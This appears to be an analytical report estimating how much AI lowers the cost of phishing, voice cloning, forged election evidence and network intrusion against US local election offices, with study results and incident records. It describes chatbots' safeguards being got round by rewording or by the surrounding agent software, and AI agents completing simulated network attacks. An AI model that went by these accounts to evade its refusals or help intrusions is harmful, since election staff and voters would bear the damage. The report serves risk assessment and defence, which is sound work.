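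An attacker in 2026 would probably pay much less than $16,120 for set-up. Heiding's group spent a year of part-time work building a research tool, while Czybik and colleagues say their workflow is straightforward to assemble from free software. If set-up cost $2,000, each click would cost $2.80, 83% less than doing the work by hand at American wages but slightly more than at Russian ones. AI therefore saves the most per click for attackers whose labor is expensive, and far less for a foreign intelligence service with cheap staff.

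AI would still save time. One person would need 933 hours, or about 23 working weeks, to write to 8,000 offices. At the German trial's 45 seconds per email, a single graphics processor would finish in 100 hours.

In a small campaign, by contrast, an attacker targeting ten particular offices could write all the emails by hand in 70 minutes and expect two or three clicks. Using AI would save about $40 but produce only one click. Until AI-written emails match the click rate of human-written ones outside a small student trial, a patient attacker with a short list has little reason to use AI to write the emails.

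### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

Listeners can mistake an artificial voice for a human one, or mistake a clone for the person it copies. The second mistake matters more when a caller sounds like someone the clerk knows.

Studies differ on how well people detect AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment, in English and Mandarin, in which listeners spotted deepfakes about 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The survey also covers a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, who used a commercial cloning system and found that listeners were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

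In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to recordings of scam calls and correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI in only 37.5% of them. Their measured ability to tell the voices apart was about zero after statistically accounting for their slight bias towards answering "human".

People's error rates in spotting fakes rose across these studies, from 27% to 40% to 62.5%. Better cloning probably caused at least part of the increase, but these figures cannot measure how much, because the studies used different voices, software and listeners, and the last had very few people.

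Barrington's listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person around 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (2026), a much larger test with 1,290 listeners, found a rate of 59%. Its listeners also mistook two different real people for the same speaker 26% of the time, so some of the clones' apparent success comes from people being poor at comparing voices.

All these listeners knew they were judging voices. A clerk answering the phone in election week has no such warning, and a poor connection hides flaws in a cloned voice, but the clerk may have known the supposed caller for years. None of the tests measured whether anyone would act on a caller's request, so they give no value for p, the chance of success.

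The price of voice cloning is unlikely to deter attackers. Faking a state official in the Arizona exercise took only free or cheap tools, and private individuals made the robocall that imitated President Biden in January 2024. An impostor without a clone can still claim to be from a help desk or a vendor, where the clerk would not expect to know the voice. Cloning raises the chance of success mainly when the clerk knows the voice being imitated, and then the clerk usually has the real person's number and can call back.

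### Fake evidence of election fraud

Before the 2026 midterms, researchers tested whether chatbots would help fabricate evidence that an election was rigged. Toluse Olorunnipa described such tests in The Atlantic that October, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and of another trying to vote with a foreign passport. They also made fake government documents and deepfake videos of officials appearing to confirm conspiracy theories.

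Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes a study the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. In the first part, all six chatbots tested declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure. But every tool the center asked for images, audio or video produced convincing false content, including a memo on federal letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked if they were genuine, most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves.

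Some tools left out an incriminating detail instead of refusing, but the researchers found that another company's tool would put it back. In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) likewise concluded from tests of six popular models that people can easily get around the safeguards.

The center repeated its image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one of the companies behind the six image generators, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

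It is hard to say whether safeguards have weakened since the previous presidential election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reports that four image generators, each given 40 requests about the 2024 election, produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Brennan Center's finding, which is that each tool produced at least some convincing fakes. The October rerun is a better guide because it repeated the same requests, but its results were mixed.

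These tests show that anyone can now get a realistic forgery from a mainstream product. They don't show how much money that saves, because a forger could already fake a memo with an image editor, and the researchers did not measure how long that takes or what it costs. AI probably reduces the skill needed most of all, so new attackers are likely to use fabricated media. Stricter safeguards would stop some of them, but others could switch to image software that is free to download, as Musser argued about propaganda.

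These tests also don't measure the burden on an election office. A fake photo of ballot stuffing may lead to hundreds of calls from worried voters or to none, depending on who shares it and who believes it.

### How far the results apply to election clerks

None of these experiments was designed to test election staff. The people who clicked were students, university employees, company workers and retired volunteers. The Arizona exercise did involve election officials, but it was a rehearsal and produced no click rates. The closest political target was the UK Parliament. According to Czybik and colleagues, a researcher named Hazell used AI to write phishing emails to more than 600 of its members, at a few cents each, but never sent them.

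Clerks could be easier to deceive than university staff. They have to open messages from strangers, including voters, candidates and vendors, and a clerk who works alone has no colleague to ask. But many clerks have heard about phishing for years, and a false detail about election procedure would stand out to them. A reasonable guess is that 10% to 25% of clerks would click on a well-tailored email, the range between the click rates for AI-written and human-written emails at Braunschweig, but no experiment has confirmed this.

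After clicking a link, the recipient usually still has to enter a password or open a file before the attacker gets access, and an office that requires a second proof of identity can often stop an intruder who has the password. A break-in could therefore cost much more than the $0.30 click in the table. If one click in ten led to a usable login, each login would cost $3 with AI and $167 by hand. Any human work after the click would reduce the percentage saved by using AI.

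Mail filters are another difference. The university in Braunschweig told its filter to let the test emails through, and Heiding's group rewrote its control email until the mail programs they tried accepted it. This may matter less than it seems, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 test emails that the German researchers ran through it. They thought a filter could have caught more once it had learned the sender names, which an attacker can change.

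AI may do better as a filter. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, an election office would lose about one in seven genuine messages from voters, which it could not accept. If a larger test showed a low false-alarm rate, offices could use the same kind of software that lowers the cost of phishing to make it less likely to succeed.

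Ethics partly explains the lack of direct evidence. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* deliberately did not send its emails to the people it had profiled, and instead asked participants to rate how suspicious the messages looked. Deceiving clerks shortly before an election would be even harder to justify. The German trial avoided some of these problems by working within the university's existing training, with approval from its staff council and an explanation for everyone who clicked. A state election office that trains county staff could do the same in a year without a major election and compare AI-written emails with the ones its trainers already use.

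## Tests of AI agents that break into computer networks

A stolen password usually opens one account. To copy a county's files or lock them for ransom, an attacker has to get from that account to other machines. Until recently this took a skilled person, but AI agents can now do much of the work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its instructions. A person sets the goal and may do nothing else. The model chooses a step, the software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one, until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget.

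Researchers often test these agents on a cyber range, a simulated network with its own machines, accounts and security flaws. They give the agent a starting point and a goal, then record how far it gets. AI companies charge by the token (a piece of a word), so the price of a run depends on how much text the agent reads and writes.

### The British tests of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated small-company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same amount of computation in February 2026. Using ten times as much computation improved results by up to 59% and required no technical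 skill.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. According to The Decoder, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them, but did not know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

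AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute had planted a route for the models to find on earlier ranges, but it didn't plant one on Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

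Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but needed $429 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, but are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

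Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The range had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after a first break-in, though without any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

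Members of the public would get more refusals from the models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. An intrusion takes many requests, so refusals at that rate would interrupt most attempts, although an attacker can reword a request and try again.

The models also do worse on some other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none in the top category, "Elite".

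### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten penetration testers, people whom organisations pay to look for ways into their systems. The testers worked on a large university's computer science networks, which were real rather than simulated and had about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work in parallel.

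The researchers scored each participant on the difficulty and severity of the flaws they found. One version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several companies, came second of 15. The paper's abstract mentions this result alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of a different version, which ran only on OpenAI's GPT-5 and came seventh. The second-place version cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 the researchers assumed for a person.

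The table works out what each valid finding cost over ten hours, the period on which the researchers compared them.

| | Rank | Cost per hour | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | $59 | 9 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | $18 | 6 | $30 |
| Best professional | 1 | $60 | 13 | $46 |
| Average of the ten professionals | – | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |

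The best professional therefore cost less per finding than the better version of ARTEMIS. But $60 an hour is an average American salary divided by working hours, and specialists hired for a single job cost more. Each participant in the study received $2,000 and was asked to work at least ten hours. At that price, the professionals' findings cost an average of $290 each.

A count of flaws is also only a rough measure of the cost of an attack, since an intruder may need just one. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. ARTEMIS worked poorly with graphical screens and so missed a serious flaw that most of them found, but it exploited an old server that the professionals could not open in their web browsers. Depending on the version, 18% to 45% of its reports were wrong, and an attacker would lose time on those.

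As in the British tests, the defenders held back. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through suspicious activity they would normally have stopped. Every participant, human or AI, also started with a student account.

Two of the other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same models without any refusals, so whether a model's safeguards work may depend on the software around it.

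### Compared with the price of human work

Mythos is probably cheaper than a human expert on The Last Ones, although an estimate from April 2026 could be used to argue the opposite. In a personal blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) estimated that Mythos cost $2,900 to $3,500 for each complete success. An expert who took 14 hours at British rates would cost $1,750 to $2,625. But Bowley had to guess the price of a run, and the guess was probably too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later put a full-length run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so it would have had to cost more than $525 a run, about six times the Opus figure, for the expert to be cheaper.

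Nobody has published an estimate of how long a person would take to complete Zero Energy, the harder range. AISI has given estimates of both 14 and 20 hours for the easier one. At $60 an hour, the lower estimate comes to $840, five times the median cost of using GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

The table below adds the cost of this step to the cost of phishing. It uses the earlier figures of $3 for a login obtained with AI and $167 for one obtained by hand, which were calculated by assuming that one click in ten leads to a usable login.

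| | Getting a login | Taking over the network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | $167 | $840 | $1,007 |
| AI writes the emails, a person does the rest | $3 | $840 | $843 |
| AI does both | $3 | $168 | $171 |

As Amdahl's law would suggest, AI that only writes emails reduces the total by just 16%. AI that does both reduces it by 83%.

The totals leave out much of the work in an attack. The attacker has to set up the agent, get around its safeguards or find a model without any, and hide where the attack comes from. Once the agent is inside the network, someone has to decide which files are worth taking, and a criminal who wants money has to negotiate a ransom and launder it. An attacker who only wants to disrupt an office can skip those last steps.

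The largest omission is the chance of getting caught. AISI's April tests did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms, so the tests gave them no reason to avoid detection. A careful person might succeed more often than AI against a monitored network. Based on the figures above, AI would lose its price advantage if it succeeded about one sixth as often as a person. No published test shows whether AI's relative success rate would be above or below that level.

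### How similar is a county network?

None of these tests copied a county's network. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, as a small town hall might, but an office that relies on the county for computer support may share a larger network with other departments. A large county's network would be closer in size to the university network that ARTEMIS searched, but the university used mostly Unix systems, and government offices tend to use Windows.

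These tests had no defenders, which is probably less of a flaw when applying the results to a small office than to a large company. A clerk who works alone is unlikely to have anyone watching the network at night. Zero Energy also had an expert-reviewed security design, which few small offices can afford. A small office might therefore be easier for an agent to break into than Zero Energy. An office whose county or state pays for round-the-clock monitoring would be harder, but nobody has measured how much harder.

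Real offices also have staff who open attachments, suppliers with remote access, and email or voter records that another organisation may host. It is hard to say whether these differences make them easier or harder to attack than the test networks. None of the tests included voting machines or vote-counting equipment. An agent that took over an office's network could expose files or stop staff from working, but would not necessarily be able to change a vote.

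Counties can use the same software to look for their own weaknesses. A penetration test usually lasts one to two weeks, or 40 to 80 hours. For that time, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS would cost about $730 to $1,460, compared with $2,400 to $4,800 for a person at $60 an hour. The county would still need someone to sort out the false reports and fix the real flaws, and in an office of two people, staff time may be scarcer than money.

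### A cheaper attack or new attackers?

By the standard used here, an agent that breaks into a county network speeds up an existing kind of attack. Criminals were locking local governments' files long before 2022, and skilled people can do everything the agents did. AISI saw models on its ranges do what it called "original and experimental security research" for the first time, testing ideas and building their own tools, but human intruders do that too.

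The NCSC also said that the AI-assisted attacks organisations reported in late 2026 exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported. The agency's tone was more urgent after the Zero Energy result. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that AI's progress had changed their risks.

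But a comparison with the typical attacker leaves out people who have never attacked anyone because they did not know how. The best evidence about them is *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical users had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of hacking puzzles. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In 2026 the researchers gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an agent made for programmers, which solved each one in under an hour at a total cost of less than $20.

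The researchers ran the agent themselves and did not test novices. But their instructions were simple and contained no real security knowledge, and their only other task was to deal with programs that got stuck. Someone who can install Claude Code could probably have done the same, at least where its safeguards allowed it. The puzzles had no defenders and were smaller and tidier than a county network.

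Unskilled attackers could already rent malware or download a script, but a script works only on networks with the weakness it exploits. An agent can adapt to the network it is attacking. Someone with $840 could also have hired a skilled intruder, but would have had to find a person willing to commit a crime and trust that person not to talk. Using an agent saves $670, but not needing an accomplice may matter more to an angry county resident.

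The model's safeguards then prevent some of the attacks that a professional's conscience or fear of arrest used to prevent. Open-weight models lack this protection because anyone can download and run them privately, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If that gap holds, open models would have caught up with the first version of Mythos between August and November 2026, and would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap may not hold for jumps in capability as large as the recent ones.

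An agent mostly saves time and money for a foreign intelligence service, which already has skilled staff. New attackers, who lacked the skill to break into a network without an agent, probably matter more to local election offices. Many people have been angry with these offices since 2020, and very few of them had that skill. Most still won't try, because breaking in is a serious crime with or without AI.

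The only new kind of attack that autonomous agents could make possible is one on a very large number of jurisdictions at once. To break into all of the roughly 8,000 local jurisdictions in the week before an election, at 14 hours each, an attacker would need 2,800 skilled people working full time. A government could afford the $6.7 million in wages but would struggle to find the people. Agents could in principle do it in a day or two for about $1.3 million. However, AISI tested agents on only one network at a time. Thousands of simultaneous intrusions would also be hard to hide from the company providing the model, unless the attacker ran an open model on private machines.

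## Reports of phishing and intrusions at election offices

Incident records can show whether the attacks researchers have tested are reaching real election offices, provided there is a baseline from before late 2022 to compare them with.

### Before generative AI

Russian military intelligence began its 2016 campaign against local election officials by sending phishing emails to employees of an election technology vendor to get their passwords, as EI-ISAC and four similar organisations recounted in *2024 Election Threat Landscape*. The vendor denied that this had worked, but the US National Security Agency thought the attackers had probably got into at least one account. The attackers then posed as the vendor's staff and sent malicious documents to 122 election officials. On election day, the electronic poll books used to check in voters failed at one of the vendor's customers. Some crashed,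 others wrongly showed that people had already voted, and state officials ordered a switch to paper lists. The cause is still unclear, and Russian involvement is only suspected.

Writing the emails faster would hardly have changed this campaign. Even if the Russians had tailored all 122 by hand, one person could have written them in about 14 hours, at the seven minutes each that the researcher in Braunschweig took. The emails were believable because of who appeared to have sent them.

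In October 2021, election officials in at least nine states received emails about invoices, a subject that needs no tailoring because every office pays bills. Martin (2022) reported in *FBI Reports Phishing Campaign Targeting Election Officials* that the emails came from hijacked accounts and linked to websites that stole passwords. The FBI inferred from the emails' timing that someone had coordinated them. CISA passed the warning on to federal, state and local officials in *FBI Releases PIN on Phishing Campaign against U.S. Election Officials*.

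Other attackers targeted websites and databases. On election day in 2019, someone tried to insert malicious code into the website of Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose. According to Security Affairs, the state's systems detected the attempt, which LaRose called "relatively unsophisticated". In 2020, hackers linked to Iran got into a local government's website for reporting election results, but the attack was stopped before they could post false results.

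The number of attempts also rose as elections approached. The Washington Times (2018), citing The Boston Globe, reported that the Department of Homeland Security logged more than 160 suspected attempts to interfere with the 2018 midterms between August and October. The average was about two a day, but by late October the department was logging up to ten. A similar rise in the last weeks before a later election could therefore happen without AI.

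Few of these attacks did visible damage. In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the FBI and CISA (2022) said they had no reports suggesting that a cyberattack had ever stopped a registered voter from voting, compromised any ballots or made voter registration data inaccurate. Attempts were common before generative AI, but none were known to have stopped people from voting, with the possible exception of the 2016 poll book failures, which hackers may have caused.

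### What offices reported in 2024

Almost two years after ChatGPT's launch, EI-ISAC wrote in an October 2024 paper that the year's reports continued to match those from previous election cycles. Spam and phishing were still the most commonly reported problems. Many of the emails were part of mass campaigns that also went to other industries, and they typically imitated a known person or organisation and asked the reader to open a document. Offices also often reported attempts to guess passwords and scanning, in which software probes a network for weak points.

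EI-ISAC's analysts would probably have noticed if AI had by then caused a large increase in phishing at election offices, or led most attackers to switch from generic emails to tailored ones. A moderate increase is harder to rule out because the paper gives no totals. The paper also came out well before the AI agents of 2026, so it is not evidence about attacks that use them.

Attackers did change some tactics, but for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside documents, in files from the internet. Attackers had relied on macros to install malware, so they switched to other attachments, including files for the note-taking program OneNote. EI-ISAC saw more OneNote files in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, so the timing alone could wrongly suggest that AI caused the change.

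In October 2023 an election office employee received an email with a QR code and an instruction to scan it by the next day to "complete the due task". The code led to a fake login page and moved the victim from an office computer, which security staff may monitor, to a phone, which they probably don't. EI-ISAC also saw more thread hijacking, in which attackers steal a real email conversation and use parts of it in their own messages. This makes the messages personal and believable without AI.

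EI-ISAC had not seen any ransomware group claim to be targeting election offices directly, but in 2024 it received a report of an attack on a county that also affected the clerk's office. Across state, local, tribal and territorial government as a whole, reported ransomware incidents rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2024 to 70 in the second. An increase that small could easily be due to chance, and EI-ISAC did not link any of these incidents to AI.

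EI-ISAC and its co-authors also wrote that they had received no reports of attackers using generative AI for novel cyberattacks. This supports CISA's forecast that AI would probably bring no new risks in 2024, though the two sources are not fully independent because CISA funding supported the paper. The statement covers only novel attacks, so attackers could still have used AI to write ordinary phishing emails. The organisations thought it highly likely that attackers would increasingly use AI to write phishing emails and develop malware.

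### Why AI rarely shows up in a report

EI-ISAC relied on its members to report what they saw. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs EI-ISAC, says in its *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024) that its analysts handled these reports from 21 October to 6 November 2024. They watched for notable changes in activity and sent members regular updates. More than 1,000 people joined EI-ISAC's election day situation room. Even if 1,000 people had each represented a different local jurisdiction, about seven in eight jurisdictions would have had nobody there, though they could still report by phone or email.

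A clerk who reports a phishing email can pass on the message, the sender's address and any link or attachment. An analyst can then check whether the link leads to a fake login page and whether the address has appeared in other attacks. Neither check shows whether the sender used AI to write the text. Good grammar is weak evidence of AI use, since an attacker can copy a real invoice or reuse stolen correspondence.

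Proof that an attacker used AI usually has to come from the attacker's side, for instance from a confession, a seized computer or an AI company's records. In May 2024, OpenAI, which can see how people use its models, disrupted five influence campaigns that had used them to write or translate material. An election office can't see how attackers use AI models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with an AI company.

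The absence of proven AI-written phishing emails is weak evidence that attackers aren't using AI. Suppose election offices report 500 phishing emails and AI wrote half of them, but analysts can prove this for only one in 1,000 AI-written emails. There would be a 78% chance that analysts couldn't prove it for any of the emails. The lack of reports is better evidence that novel attacks haven't happened, because such an attack would stand out even if nobody knew what software the attackers used.

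### A 1,265% rise in phishing

EI-ISAC concluded that criminals were likely using generative AI for phishing. It cited the security company SlashNext, which had found a 1,265% increase in phishing email activity between the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the third quarter of 2023. The conclusion is probably right, but this figure is poor evidence for it.

A rise of 1,265% means nearly 14 times as much phishing, so an office that had received 20 phishing emails a month would have received 273. Yet EI-ISAC's members reported much the same pattern as in earlier cycles. Mail filters might have hidden such an increase from staff, but only by cutting the share of phishing emails they let through to about one fourteenth of what it had been. It seems more likely that election offices saw a far smaller increase, if any.

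SlashNext's figure is also a before-and-after comparison, so it does not isolate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in those months, including the attackers' response to Microsoft's new rules. A company that sells phishing protection may also count more phishing simply because it has gained customers or improved its detection. EI-ISAC did not give the numbers behind the percentage.

It is also unclear how AI could have caused such a rise so quickly. To send 14 times as many emails, an attacker needs not only cheaper writing but also more addresses, more accounts to send from and ways past the filters. AI may help with some of that, but SlashNext's percentage does not show that it did. A count of all phishing also does not separate out tailored emails, where AI saves the most.

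### Thousands of new web addresses

A 2026 count has similar problems. The security company Check Point found about 1,300 newly registered domains containing "election" in January 2026 and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Attackers register such domains for fake voter information sites and phishing emails, but candidates, campaign groups and news sites also register them, especially in an election year. Without the share that proved malicious and the same count for January 2022, the figures cannot show that attacks increased.

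The keywords are only a rough guide, because "selection" contains "election" and "devoted" contains "vote". A simple search would therefore include some shops and churches unless Check Point removed them.

AI can save an attacker time in writing convincing pages for a fake site, but it does not make the domain name cheaper to register. The count includes registered domains even if their sites are empty.

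In a forecast for the 2026 midterms, Check Point warned that local governments, among others, could face phishing, password theft and AI-generated deception, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hackers Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections, Report Says* (2026) reported that the company had not seen widespread attacks on voting systems or vote counting.

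### The loss of incident data

By 2026 it was harder to tell what was happening at election offices than in 2024, because the system for collecting reports had lost much of its federal support. EI-ISAC still exists, but election offices now become members by joining its sister organisation for state and local governments, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). MS-ISAC introduced membership fees on 23 June 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *The Crucial Role of Cybersecurity for U.S. Election Offices*. A fee is most likely to deter the small offices that already have the least security help, so the remaining members may no longer be typical of election offices.

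Election offices are also losing free software that detects intrusions on their computers. Federal funding for it ended on 1 October 2025, but offices already in the program keep it free until 31 December 2026, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Tools & Resources*. These offices still had it for the midterms. From January 2027, those that don't pay for a replacement may miss intrusions that the software would have caught, and so not report them.

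CISA has withdrawn from much of this work too. It was largely absent from election coordination in several states in November 2025 (OPB, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*, 2025). It published a security plan for the 2026 midterms only 40 days before them (ABC News, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan*, 2026). Some election officials thought that was too late, and told DiMolfetta (*Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, 2026) that staffing cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

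In earlier federal elections, CISA ran a war room to exchange information with state and local officials, and in 2024 it updated reporters every few hours. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), expected the agency to be largely absent on election day in 2026. CNN found that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

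Officials can still report incidents elsewhere. In its *Election Incident Response Sheet* (2026), the U.S. Election Assistance Commission encourages them to share information with each other, local police, federal agencies and state fusion centers, where different levels of government pool intelligence on threats. But sharing is voluntary, and an office may report an incident to one of these bodies, several or none. Someone would have to combine the reports and remove duplicates to produce a national total.

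These changes make any trend since 2024 unreliable. Attacks may have become more common as the data got worse. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that AI was giving foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages.

### Campaigns since 2025

In June 2025, attackers broke into Arizona's online portal for candidates and replaced the candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic Republic. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026) attributes the attack to a group believed to have ties to Iran and does not mention AI in its account of the attack. It reports that voter registration data and election results were unaffected. The portal belonged to the state, but this kind of attack was not new, since Iran-linked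 hackers had gained access to a local election website in 2020.

The Federal Voting Assistance Program, which helps military personnel and Americans abroad to vote, warned election officials about an April 2026 phishing campaign that used its name. According to the program's *Phishing Campaign Impersonating FVAP.gov* (2026), the emails posed as a newsletter and contained links meant to collect information or install software. The program did not mention AI or state how many people had received the emails or clicked on them. The approach closely resembles the one in 2016, when attackers impersonated a vendor. In September 2024, EI-ISAC learned that someone had emailed a local election office while posing as a national election organisation.

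A fake newsletter can go to every office unchanged, so AI would save attackers little work on tailoring it. But AI could write a new version of the email whenever filters started blocking the old one.

The most successful phishing campaign of the period mainly targeted people outside election offices. The FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) reported in March that hackers associated with Russian intelligence had got into thousands of accounts on messaging apps, particularly Signal. The victims included current and former US officials, political figures and journalists. The hackers posed as the app's support service and asked for verification codes, or sent links that connected their own devices to the victim's account. By June they were also asking for the keys to victims' backups, which would let them read old messages, according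 to the agencies' *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026).

The agencies did not attribute any of this campaign to AI, and the wording of the messages suggests that people wrote at least some of them. One message warned of suspicious activity on the victim's device, "which have led to data leak", a mistake that current chatbots rarely make. The hackers may have reused an old text or asked a chatbot to include mistakes. Either way, thousands of people fell for the campaign, so it did not need polished English to succeed.

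This campaign could affect local election officials, even though neither notice names them as targets. In the Arizona exercise, participants exposed a fake recording by checking its instructions in group chats with the secretary of state's office. An attacker who had taken over a colleague's account could confirm the false instructions in such a chat. Offices that plan to use messaging apps as a check on cloned voices therefore need to protect their accounts on those apps.

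### Warnings before the midterms

Federal warnings in October 2026 were firmer about AI when the victims were members of the public. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), dated 15 October, stated as fact that scammers use AI to produce realistic voices, images and messages that impersonate candidates, campaigns and government bodies. Its examples were schemes to take money or personal data from voters and donors. In one, scammers tell people they are not registered to vote and send them a link to a fake state registration page. This could lead worried voters to contact their clerk's office, but the scheme does not target clerks. On the same day, the FBI (2026) published a separate notice about threats to election workers, including clerks, that did not mention AI.

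A day later, the FBI and CISA warned election officials about AI-assisted phishing. According to the summary of the alert in EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), criminals "could exploit" AI to write emails and texts that seem to come from election authorities, campaigns or other trusted organisations. The article mentioned no election office that had received such a message. The warning shows what the agencies feared and may reflect unpublished intelligence, but it is not evidence of a recorded attack.

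Officials in two states have described attempted intrusions as routine. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said hackers tried to get into the state's election and business files every day, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. In 2022, a Mississippi state senator called "hundreds, if not thousands" of attempted intrusions on state websites typical, according to PBS News' *U.S. vote counting unaffected by cyberattacks, officials say*. The two statements can't show whether attacks increased, because officials may count every automated scan as an attempt.

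### Election day 2026

The first reports from 3 November described few serious problems. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a bomb threat in Ohio and equipment failures in New York and Florida that led to unfounded claims of interference. Analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 that evening, according to *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator.

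An election-day spike in traffic to an election office's website can come from a denial-of-service attack or from voters who still have a ballot at home and are looking for a drop box. Traffic from a few computers repeating the same request would point to an attack, while traffic from many home connections and phones in the state would look more like voters. Neither pattern would show whether AI was involved.

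The table compares attacks and suspicious events since 2023 with earlier cases.

| Method | Before late 2022 | Since 2023 | AI use in the later case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails in a trusted organisation's name | Election vendor, 2016 | Federal Voting Assistance Program, April 2026 | Not mentioned |
| Emails leading to fake login pages | Invoices in nine states, October 2021 | QR code, October 2023 | Not mentioned |
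| Break-in at an election website | Local results site, 2020 | Arizona candidate portal, June 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Failed attack on a state election office | Ohio, 2019 | Online services, November 2026 | Not shown |
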